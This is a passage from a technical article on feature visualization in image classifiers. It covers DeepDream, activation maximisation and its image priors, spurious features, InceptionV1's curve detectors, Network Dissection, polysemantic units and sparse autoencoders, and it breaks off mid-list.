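The rate at which $L$ rises with an activation is the activation itself, so the first channel gets three times the push of the second. The gradient for the pixels is $3u+v$, and a step of size 0.1 gives

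$$x'=x+0.1\,(3u+v),\qquad u\cdot x'=3.3,\qquad v\cdot x'=1.1$$

Each step multiplies both activations by 1.1. After ten steps they are about 7.8 and 2.6, and the gap between them has grown from 2 to 5.2. The rescaling in the real procedure changes the rate of growth, but in this example it affects both channels equally, so the ratio stays at three to one.

If a third channel has a weighted sum of −0.5, the ReLU sets its activation to 0 and blocks its gradient. The channel then has no effect on how DeepDream changes the image, even if it is important for other photographs. DeepDream therefore amplifies what the layer already responds to in the image.

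TensorFlow's version maximises the average activation instead of the sum of squares, so it increases every active channel at the same rate. With the same step size, ten steps would raise the two activations from 3 and 1 to 4 and 2. The silent channel would still stay at zero.

Real filters overlap, so a pattern added for one channel can activate another, which DeepDream then amplifies too. This is probably how whole animals develop from slight resemblances. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe a cloud that looks a little like a bird. Each change makes it more birdlike, which strengthens the bird-related activations at the next step.

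Miller's article *DeepDream*, adapted from his book *The Artist in the Machine*, describes the picture Mordvintsev made on the night of 18 May 2015, when he first had the idea. He started from a photograph of a cat, and in the result the cat had extra pairs of eyes on its head and haunches, as well as features of a dog. The calculation stops at the chosen layer and doesn't use the later layers, which turn the representation into a class, so the picture doesn't show that the network classified the cat as a dog.

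### Layers, training data and animals

The choice of layer determines how complex the added patterns are. Early layers of GoogLeNet produce strokes, edges and textures, which make a photograph look like an impressionist painting. Higher layers produce eyes, faces and whole objects.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows the same progression for a single concept. Its method resembles DeepDream, but it maximises $v\cdot a$, where $a$ is the layer's activations and $v$ is a direction associated with a named concept. For "car" in ResNet-50, the earlier layers gave box-like shapes unrecognisable as cars, while the later ones gave whole sections of cars. The pictures were selected, but they suggest that a concept's direction can represent quite different visual features in different layers.

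Mordvintsev and colleagues attribute the many animals in their pictures to the training data, which they say were mostly images of animals. According to Miller, ImageNet includes 118 dog breeds, more than a tenth of the usual 1,000 classes. A network that has to tell so many breeds apart probably devotes many channels to fur, snouts and eyes. Each of these channels adds to the sum of squares whenever something in the photograph activates it, even if the resemblance is slight. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in GoogLeNet that seems to respond mainly to dog fur, but also responded to a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

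The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the training data. Mordvintsev and colleagues also used a GoogLeNet trained on MIT's Places collection, which contains photographs of scenes. From random noise, it produced pictures full of architectural forms. Nobody counted the objects in the two sets of pictures, but the networks share a design, so the difference is hard to explain without the training data.

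The starting photograph also affects what appears. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. A dog's face in a DeepDream picture therefore suggests that the layer responds to doglike patterns and that something in the photograph triggered this response. It does not show which units are responsible, because the whole layer contributes to the objective.

Artists and musicians soon used DeepDream to transform photographs and video. In 2017, researchers at the University of Sussex showed people DeepDream-processed video in virtual reality, and the viewers reported experiences similar in some ways to psychedelic states.

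### The dumbbell with an arm attached

*Inceptionism* also contains images generated for whole classes, such as "banana". Mordvintsev and colleagues started from noise and adjusted it towards the class, while requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Because the target was a class rather than an intermediate layer, these images involve the part of the network that makes the decision.

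Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The generated images make it likely that arms were common in the training photographs of dumbbells, but they cannot show that every photograph had one, which anyone with the training set could check by counting. An arm could appear in a generated image even if only half the photographs had one, as long as arms were more common with dumbbells than with the competing classes.

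We can infer even less from the pictures about how the network classifies real photographs. We can illustrate this with three invented networks in which the dumbbell logit is the sum of one contribution from the dumbbell and one from the arm. The strongest competing class always has a logit of 3.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the dumbbell | 5 | 2 | 5 |
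| Contribution of the arm | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dumbbell with an arm | 7: "dumbbell" | 4: "dumbbell" | 9: "dumbbell" |
| Dumbbell without an arm | 5: "dumbbell" | 2: other class | 5: "dumbbell" |
| Arm without a dumbbell | 2: other class | 2: other class | 4: "dumbbell" |

Network A classifies all three photographs correctly. Network B fails to recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor, and network C classifies a bare arm as a dumbbell. Activation maximisation would produce an image containing an arm for all three networks, because an arm raises the dumbbell logit in each of them.

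To tell these networks apart, a researcher needs photographs of dumbbells without arms and arms without dumbbells. Ideally, the researcher would photograph the same dumbbell in the same place with and without a hand around it, then photograph the same arm gripping something else, such as a broom handle. Comparing the logits would show how much each object contributes, and comparing the predicted classes would show whether that contribution is large enough to change the prediction.

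Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues ran the second half of this test on other classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022). They call a feature that merely accompanies an object "harmful" if it is enough to trigger the object's class without the object, as the arm is in network C. One example is the bird feeder in the hummingbird class. About 15% of the training photographs they checked for that class showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. An image they generated from plain grey to maximise one component of the hummingbird logit showed a feeder and no hummingbird.

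Because of that image, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. Four ImageNet classifiers all labelled the examples in their paper "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. These photographs are much stronger evidence than a generated picture. They show that a feeder can be enough to produce the label, but not how often it is, because the researchers selected photographs that the classifiers got wrong.

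A real classifier has also made Network B's kind of mistake. Neuhaus and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier failed to recognise a cow on a beach, where the usual grass was missing.

"Dumbbell" is one of the 100 classes in the collection of misleading photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues assembled, so some accompanying feature can trigger that label, but the feature may not be an arm. *SpurLens* (2025) tested the same 100 classes on five newer models that process both images and text, using possible cues suggested by GPT-4. The cues that most affected dumbbell recognition were a kettlebell, a yoga block, a fitness tracker and floor tiles, with gaps of 6 to 13 percentage points. None is an arm, but these models learned from different data, so the result is little evidence about the network that Mordvintsev and colleagues used in 2015.

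## How much of a synthesised picture comes from the network?

Activation maximisation without constraints usually produces fine-grained noise that strongly excites the chosen unit but means nothing to people. One reason is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit takes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels in a small photograph, with brightness measured from 0 to 1 and each weight either 0.1 or −0.1. If every pixel moves by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9, but a viewer would see only a faint grain. *Feature Visualization* links the noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, such as the panda that VGG-16 labelled a busby.

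The structure of a convolutional network adds noise to the picture. When a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, every second pixel lies under two positions of the filter and the others lie under one. If all the weights and backward signals equal 1, the gradient along the row is 1, 2, 1, 2, so each gradient step adds fine stripes that correspond to no feature. *Feature Visualization* identifies such filters and pooling as an important source of the noise, but says that nobody fully understands it.

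### Constraints written by hand

The simplest remedy is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, called total variation:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\; h(x)-\lambda\sum_{i,j}\big(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\big)$$

The penalty is 3 for a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, but only 1 for a clean edge, 0, 0, 1, 1. It therefore removes noise first, but it weakens real edges too. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) notes that Yosinski and colleagues used blurring in 2015 and also penalised large pixel values.

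*Feature Visualization* extends DeepDream's random shifts to other random transformations. At every step, it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. Suppose a neuron has the filter (1, −1, 1, −1), and a row of pixels contains the same alternating pattern. The weighted sum is 4, but a shift of one pixel changes it to −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. The same shift barely changes a broad stripe, so the search favours broad patterns.

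A third remedy changes the coordinates of the search. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Instead of changing pixels, the procedure changes the strength $c$ of each wave through a rescaled number $z$, where $c=wz$ and $w$ is larger for waves that are stronger in natural images. A step of gradient ascent on $z$ then changes the wave by

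$$\Delta c=\eta\,w^{2}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial c}$$

If $w$ is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, the same gradient changes the broad wave 100 times as much. Noise can still develop, but more slowly. *Feature Visualization* reports visibly better pictures, but leaves open whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different maximum.

A single picture shows only one of the things that excite a unit, and none of these constraints changes that. With a diversity term, several pictures are generated at once and penalised for resembling one another. *Feature Visualization* measures resemblance by comparing which channels are active together in each picture. For one GoogLeNet unit, a single picture showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures had no eyes, and one had upward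 curves, so dog fur was the better description. But the diversity term can also introduce irrelevant details, including eyes.

### Rebuilding a photograph from one layer

Image priors matter just as much in representation inversion, which searches for an image that reproduces all the activations in a layer. If $\Phi(x_0)$ is the layer's response to a photograph $x_0$, the search is

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_x\;\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\rVert^{2}+\lambda R(x)$$

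where $R$ is a penalty that represents the prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed photographs from representations in 2015, with total variation as the penalty.

The reconstruction should match the photograph in whatever the layer retained, but it can differ in any way that leaves the activations unchanged. After two-by-two max pooling, for example, it could put the largest value in a block in any of the four positions. A smoothness penalty selects a smooth image from all those that fit.

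Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a second network, a decoder, to turn activations back into photographs. Their 2016 decoder, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, had to produce images that matched the original's pixels, matched its features in another network and could not be distinguished from real images by a third network. The last requirement encourages the decoder to fill gaps with likely content. Suppose a layer of the skin classifier retains the signs of melanoma but discards the ruler. If most melanomas in the decoder's training photographs had rulers beside them, the decoder might draw one anyway, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the layer had kept it.

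Both kinds of inversion gave much better reconstructions from lower layers than from higher ones. This fits the idea that higher layers discard detail, although a weak decoder or a failed search would also leave detail out. It helps to make several reconstructions with different priors. If something differs between them while the activations stay the same, the layer did not determine it.

### Searching inside an image generator

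Nguyen and colleagues used one of these decoders as an image prior for activation maximisation. They kept the decoder $G$ fixed and searched for the code $y$, a list of numbers, from which it would draw the most exciting image:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_y\; h(G(y))-\lambda\lVert y\rVert$$

The gradient runs from the unit back to the pixels and then through the generator to the code, so the search can reach only images that the generator can produce. The results looked far more like photographs than those of earlier methods, with whole objects in plausible colours.

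A weak prior leaves the picture unreadable, but a strong one may add a recognisable object that doesn't come from the network being studied. Suppose a channel in the skin classifier responds to any row of short parallel lines. A generator trained on photographs has rarely had to draw lines on their own, so it may draw a ruler, a comb or a piano keyboard instead. Any of these would make the channel seem more specific than it is.

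We cannot tell how much of a picture comes from the network by how realistic it looks. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images and found no correlation between how active a neuron was and how recognisable its picture was.

They therefore tested the generator with networks trained partly on unrealistic images. Each network learned 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for a third. The generator, which had learned only from normal photographs, produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for the altered classes, and mostly normal objects for the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the neurons influence the layout, colour and sharpness of the pictures, but it does not show that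 every object in a picture excites the neuron.

In another test, they looked at classes whose synthesised pictures had not shown a whole object in a typical pose. Only 2% of ImageNet's school-bus photographs showed a whole bus in a typical pose, while 31% of its table-lamp photographs showed a whole lamp in one. When they moved the typical school-bus photographs into a separate class and trained a new network, the generator drew complete buses for that class. The odd pictures had apparently reflected the training data rather than a failure of the generator.

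However, the prior depended partly on the network, because the generator had learned to invert the features of CaffeNet, the classifier used in most of the experiments. The generator worked well for a network of nearly the same design trained on scenes, but it produced worse pictures for GoogLeNet and still worse ones for a 50-layer ResNet. A picture might therefore be blurry only because the generator suits the network badly, so picture quality is a poor basis for comparing what different networks have learned.

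### Fixing the strength of every wave

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues looked for a prior that would work on newer networks without needing a generator. They first used the frequency-space method to make pictures for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, the pictures contained far more fine detail than ImageNet photographs. They had not found this problem in older networks such as VGG.

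Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. Edges appear where the peaks of many waves line up, and people's recognition of objects depends more on phase than on magnitude. The new method, MACO, sets every magnitude $r$ to its average in natural photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[h\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

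Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels and $\tau$ is a random change to the image. MACO uses only two such changes, cropping and added noise. The search can no longer fill the image with fine detail, because the strength of every fine wave is fixed.

Fel and colleagues tested 500 of the pictures for each network on six other classifiers. For a vision transformer, the other classifiers assigned 48 to 84% of MACO's pictures to the intended class, compared with 25 to 62% for the frequency-space method. For a ResNet, the ranges were 82 to 97% and 20 to 64%. MACO's pictures therefore contain features that several networks associate with the class, so they are less likely to be noise that affects only one network. However, a picture that correctly showed a peculiarity of the network under study would score poorly on this test.

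In one experiment, 174 people had to guess which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would excite a unit more. People who had seen MACO's pictures did better than those who had seen the frequency-space pictures. The frequency-space group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no pictures.

When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and noise, the target logit rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the pictures became less like real photographs of the class, so the image that excites a unit most is not the most natural one. Fixed magnitudes can hide a feature. For example, the evenly spaced marks on a ruler concentrate an image's energy in a few waves, but MACO has to spread that energy as an average photograph does. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing some features, including spurious ones, may require an image with an unnatural spectrum.

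### Vision transformers and the choice of unit

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied the frequency-space method to intermediate layers of three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. A transformer has no channels, so the study maximised the sum of the numbers at one position in every token's list. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the pictures progressed from edges to repeating tiles to fur and eyes. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse and harder to interpret.

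Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the difference to the transformer's ability to combine information from the whole image in its first layers. But they did not fix the magnitudes, and Fel and colleagues had already found that the frequency-space method leaves too much fine detail in pictures from transformers. The diffuse pictures may therefore come from the method. The study gives no scores for the pictures that could help decide between the two explanations.

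The choice of unit can also make a picture unreadable. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, identified the six neurons that contributed most to each prediction and used MACO to generate an image that excited all six. When they gave that image to the same classifier, a ResNet-50 assigned it the original label 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time.

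They then repeated the procedure with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. When they used the six most important directions instead of neurons, the figure for the transformer rose to 99%. The network and the prior were unchanged, so the neurons had been the wrong units to visualise. However, a picture can get the correct label without reproducing the evidence in the original photograph. The cosine similarity between the picture's logits and the photograph's was only 0.44, where 1 would be an exact match in direction.

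### Sampling with a diffusion model

Newer methods use diffusion models as priors. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from photographs, and generates an image by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffExplainer adjusts the numerical form of a text prompt until the resulting images strongly activate the chosen unit, while DEXTER searches for actual words. Both can produce only images that a prompt can generate, and many units respond to patterns that are hard to put into words.

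Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore guide the diffusion model with the activation itself. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw images from the distribution

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of an image under the diffusion model, $s(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose 90% of images contain no parallel lines and give an activation of 0, 9% contain fences and give 2, and 1% contain rulers and give 4. With $\beta=1$, the shares become 42.6%, 31.5% and 25.9%. With $\beta=2$, rulers make up 83.7%. Activation maximisation would return only a ruler, while moderate guidance also reveals the fences.

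This distribution differs less from $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, than any other with the same average activation. EnergyDPS only approximates this distribution. At each step, it predicts the finished image from the current noisy one, computes the gradient of the activation for that prediction and moves the noisy image in that direction.

Zhou and colleagues compared three methods on 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had extracted from DINOv3, a recent vision model. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations, so that none could win by producing attractive images that did not activate the feature.

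| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| Image quality (QualiCLIP) | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.579 |
| Image quality (NRQM) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity of shared concept, rated by people (1–4) | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| Seconds per picture | 48 | 217 | 96 |

The clarity ratings are averages of four people's scores and differ slightly from the summary figures that Zhou and colleagues give. The four people did not know which method had made which pictures, and all of them rated EnergyDPS highest on average.

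These results show that EnergyDPS makes clearer pictures at a similar activation, but not that the pictures are more accurate. The two quality scores favour images that look like good photographs, which diffusion models learn to produce. Participants rated how clearly they could see a shared concept, but nobody checked whether that concept was the one the feature responded to.

### Separating the prior from the network

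Replacing the prior can help show what it contributes. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with a diffusion model trained only on faces. One quality score fell from 0.579 to 0.479, and the other hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the pictures, but comparing the content of the pictures from the two priors would be more informative. If a feature's pictures contain hearts with both priors, the hearts probably come from the feature.

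A feature that seemed to respond to heart shapes had an average activation of about 0.001 on images the diffusion model generated without guidance, compared with 16.17 on images generated with strong guidance. The diffusion model alone was therefore not supplying the pattern that activated this feature.

Much of the rest of a picture may come from elsewhere. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the images towards both a feature and a text description of a great white shark. As they gave the text more weight, the pictures changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They present this as a warning against adding a second objective. It also shows that very different pictures can excite a feature about equally, so the activation alone does not determine what a picture depicts.

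A network with random weights would be another control. If the generator still draws recognisable animals for its units, the animals come from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar by applying the same generator to one network at intervals during training. The pictures were blurry at first and became clearer as the network's accuracy improved. Early pictures for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue sea, and later ones showed the trunks. Since the generator stayed the same, these changes must have come from the network.

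Comparing a picture's activation with those of real photographs is also useful. For one DINOv3 feature, DEXTER's best image reached only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15, close to the strongest ImageNet photographs. DEXTER's image is therefore weak evidence of what the feature detects, however realistic it looks. An activation far above that of any photograph suggests that the image is unlike anything the network normally receives. Even if the activations match, the earlier layers may not process the picture as they would a photograph.

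The most direct way to test a single picture is to edit it. If the skin classifier's channel produces a picture of a ruler, a researcher can erase the numbers and the outline, leave the tick marks, and measure the activation again. If the activation barely changes, the channel needs only the tick marks, and the prior probably supplied the rest of the ruler.

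## Which concepts have these methods found in vision networks?

Editing a synthesised picture shows which parts of it a unit needs, but not how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. A claim that a unit detects rulers, dogs or curves therefore also needs other evidence. The most thorough attempt to collect such evidence covers ten units in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet.

### Ten units that detect curves

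*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten channels in a layer called mixed3b. Each seemed to respond to curved lines at a different orientation, although the training labels named only objects and animals.

The first test of the curve detectors was activation maximisation, which always produced pictures of curves, even with a diversity term. This is good evidence that none of these units responds equally strongly to something else. But a unit could still respond weakly to something unrelated, and weak activations are far more common than strong ones.

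The researchers then looked at photographs from the whole range of activation for one of the ten, unit 379. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the synthesised picture, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. The unit's weighted sums before the ReLU were near zero mostly for straight lines or images without arcs, and most negative for curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

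Many of the photographs that excited the unit most showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check this, Cammarata and colleagues used the fact that the value before the ReLU is a simple sum:

$$z=b+\sum_j w_j a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is an activation in the previous layer, $w_j$ is the weight that connects it to the unit, and $b$ is a constant. Each product $w_j a_j$ is the exact contribution of one neuron. For each photograph, the researchers synthesised an image of the patterns behind the largest contributions. These images showed curves, which supports the curve explanation over the clock one.

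Cammarata then sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and the patches with strong activations were reliably curves.

However, the unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Many of the weak activations came from patches in which Cammarata had seen no curve. The researchers argued that strong activations should count for more, because they have a larger effect on later layers. If a unit produces 10 for each of 90 patches and 300 for each of ten others, those ten patches supply 3,000 of the 3,900 total, or 77%. Weighted this way, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's activation.

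Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They found subtle curves in many of the unlabelled cases by synthesising images of the contributions. This defence is weaker than their other evidence because the previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, so an image synthesised from its activity may look curved even if the photograph has no clear curve. Labels from a second person would have been a better check.

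### Drawing curves to order

Photographs are not labelled with each curve's radius and orientation, so the researchers drew their own curves and varied one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised unit 379's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii and was largely unaffected by colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in.

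They also drew sharp corners, to see whether the unit would respond to any shape with edges at the right angle. It responded partially, and its activation rose as they rounded the corner into an arc. Straight edges at the right orientation also activated it somewhat. "Curve" therefore describes the unit better than "edge", though the boundary between the two is not sharp. The drawings also revealed a weakness that the synthesised pictures had not shown. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

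Cammarata and colleagues tested whether the ten units detect the same shape by rotating photographs that excited one unit and measuring the activation of all ten. As one unit's activation fell, that of the unit for the next orientation rose. Together the ten units cover all orientations, with some gaps. Other units, called double curve detectors, respond to curves in two orientations and help fill these gaps.

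### Reading the weights and rebuilding the units

These experiments change the input and measure the activation, so they don't show how the network computes it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights between the simpler curve detectors in the previous layer and those in mixed3b. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each pair. If both units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form an arc, so the later unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one. If the earlier unit prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve facing the wrong way lowers the sum.

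Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that this arrangement rotates with the unit's preferred orientation. They illustrated this with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, which they chose for their especially clean weights.

The weights can also reveal whether a unit responds to something else that none of the test images contained. Olah and colleagues found no sign of this in the curve detectors, though they could not explain the role of many of the smaller weights. The curve detectors connect to units in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which we would expect curve detectors to help identify.

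Finally, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built a replacement for InceptionV1's curve detectors by setting the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of how the originals worked. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the artificial units behaved much like the originals, so the account was specific enough to produce working copies. The comparison shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect drawn curves, but it does not show how much InceptionV1's classifications depend on it.

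The same kinds of evidence can also change a unit's label. A unit in the next layer, 4a:406, appeared to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so "tilted circle" is a better description.

Some units respond to patterns that nobody had thought to look for. One family in the early layers responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts these units with curve detectors, which are unsurprising because biologists had already found them in animal brains. Olah and colleagues think the high-low frequency units help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They also describe separate groups of units in later layers for dog heads facing left and right. Each group inhibits the other, and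 both feed into units that respond to a head facing either way.

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other convolutional networks, though they call their evidence that networks learn the same features anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied the drawn-curve test to features of vision transformers. It also identified position detectors, which are active mainly when a patch lies in a certain part of the image. A synthesised picture of such a feature could easily mislead viewers, because they would look for meaning in the picture's content.

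### Matching units with labelled regions

Cammarata and colleagues spent months studying the curve detectors, though they had expected to spend a week. A large network has thousands of units, so this approach cannot cover them all. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels units automatically using Broden, a collection of images with pixel-by-pixel labels for about 1,200 concepts.

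For each unit, the method marks the area of each image where the activation is high and compares it with the area labelled for each concept. The score is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels in either area}}$$

Suppose a unit is active over 120 pixels, the label "dog" covers 100 pixels, and 40 pixels belong to both. The two areas together cover 120 + 100 − 40 = 180 pixels, so the score is 40/180, or about 0.22. The unit receives the label with the highest score.

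Because the score depends on location, it can distinguish between things that often appear in the same photograph. In the earlier example of dogs with tennis balls, a unit that responds to the ball will overlap with the label for balls but not the one for dogs. But a low score can be misleading. A unit that responds only to dogs' noses might cover 40 pixels of a dog that fills 400, which gives an IoU of 0.1 for "dog" even though every active pixel lies on a dog. The method is also limited to the concepts on its list, so a high-low frequency detector would get either no label or a wrong one.

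Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units. They rotated the axes of a layer, so that each new "unit" was a weighted combination of the old ones. A rotation preserves all the information in the layer, but fewer of the mixtures matched a concept. The match between units and concepts therefore depends on the particular units the network learned, not just on whether the concepts can be decoded from the layer.

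### Units that respond to several things

Many units respond to several unrelated things. Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues, who call such units polysemantic, report that the pictures synthesised for it contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle feature that cats and cars share.

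A single picture can easily hide the fact that a unit responds to more than one kind of thing. If a unit's activation is 10 for a cat's face and 9 for a car, activation maximisation will tend to produce the cat, and the viewer will label the unit a cat detector. Diverse pictures and photographs that span the unit's whole range of activation, as in the curve study, reduce this risk.

Polysemantic units also make the weights harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

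Olah and colleagues traced one case to a unit in the layer mixed4c that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several units that mostly detect dogs. The researchers call this superposition and suggest it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

For example, suppose two units have activations (1, 0) for a poodle, (0, 1) for a terrier and (1, 1) for a car. A neuron in the next layer can add the two activations, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. The result is 1 for the car and 0 for either dog, so the neuron detects the car even though neither of the two units is reserved for it. The scheme fails if a poodle and a terrier appear together, because they also produce (1, 1). It therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

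### From units to directions

If features are spread over several units, it makes sense to visualise combinations of units. Carter and colleagues did this in 2019 with the activation atlas. They collected activations from many photographs, placed similar ones close together on a map and averaged those in each small area. They then synthesised a picture for each average. The atlas gives an overview of what a layer represents, without a separate picture for every unit.

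Researchers can also use an atlas to find possible mistakes to test for. Noodles appeared among the patterns that InceptionV1 associated with woks. Carter and colleagues showed that this association affected the network's classifications by pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan, which could make the network classify the pan as a wok.

A sparse autoencoder looks for individual features instead of averages. It rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as

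$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the layer's units, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that pattern for the current input. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few directions. In the example above, the activations (1, 1) could mean one car or two dogs. If the autoencoder has learned a direction for each, it will choose the car, because that takes only one direction. To visualise a feature, researchers then maximise $f_i$ instead of a unit's activation.

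Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the curve detectors. Some of the directions it found closely matched the known units, while others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps between them. The autoencoder also split one double curve detector into three main directions: one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty on using many directions, the direction for both curves shrank and the single-curve directions grew. This supports Gorton's suspicion that the double direction was a fault of the autoencoder. It also shows that the features the autoencoder finds depend on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these results as examples and does not measure how common they are.

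Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* that stricter settings also discard more of the original activity. They trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 images of nerve cells grown from the stem cells of healthy people and patients with Parkinson's disease. The network classified the cells as healthy or as having one of three genetic types of the disease. The table gives the results for autoencoders with 4,096 directions. Accuracy is measured with a linear probe, which scored 90.3% on the network's own activations.

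| Sparsity penalty | Directions active at once | Variation lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 800 | 7.6 | 40% | 89.5–89.9% |
| 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% |

In the original network, single channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two different structures inside cells. The autoencoder gave cleaner results, including directions for the envelope around the nucleus. But Park and colleagues used the strictest setting for this analysis, which lost 72% of the variation in the activations. The probe's accuracy suggests that much of the lost variation was not needed to identify the cell type, but the directions still do not cover everything the network represents.

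Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, question whether single directions are the right things to look for. A curve can have any orientation $\theta$, and two numbers are enough to record it:

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

A curve at 30 degrees can be represented by the cosine and sine of its angle, (0.87, 0.50), and this point moves around a circle as the curve turns. An ordinary sparse autoencoder tends to cut this circle into slices and give each slice its own direction. A newer method learns directions in blocks, and all the directions in a block switch on or off together. In InceptionV1, a single block responded to curves at every orientation.

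The block could use 16 dimensions, but three patterns accounted for 89% of its variation. The first repeats once in a full turn, the second twice and the third three times. The second pattern is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which may explain why some curve units respond at two opposite orientations.

The same method found blocks in DINOv3 that used about three dimensions on average. One of them covered cabbages and cauliflowers. Images synthesised with MACO for points along a path through this block changed gradually from leaves to florets. A picture of any one direction would have shown only part of this range.

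Blocks also described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than single directions did, but that does not establish that each block functions as one feature in the network. In the curve study, the weights connected units of particular orientations to particular units in the next layer. Ten curve detectors and one continuous curve variable may both be useful descriptions of the same layer.

### Testing a label on new images

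Automatic methods now propose labels for units and directions much faster than people can check them. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, automate the checking too. Their method has three steps:

1. Select units with a clear preference. In the main experiments, the activation at the 99th percentile had to be more than ten times the median. Keep the 20 photographs that excite each unit most.
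2. Crop these photographs to the most active area and group similar crops. For each group, choose the two best-matching phrases from a fixed list, using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.
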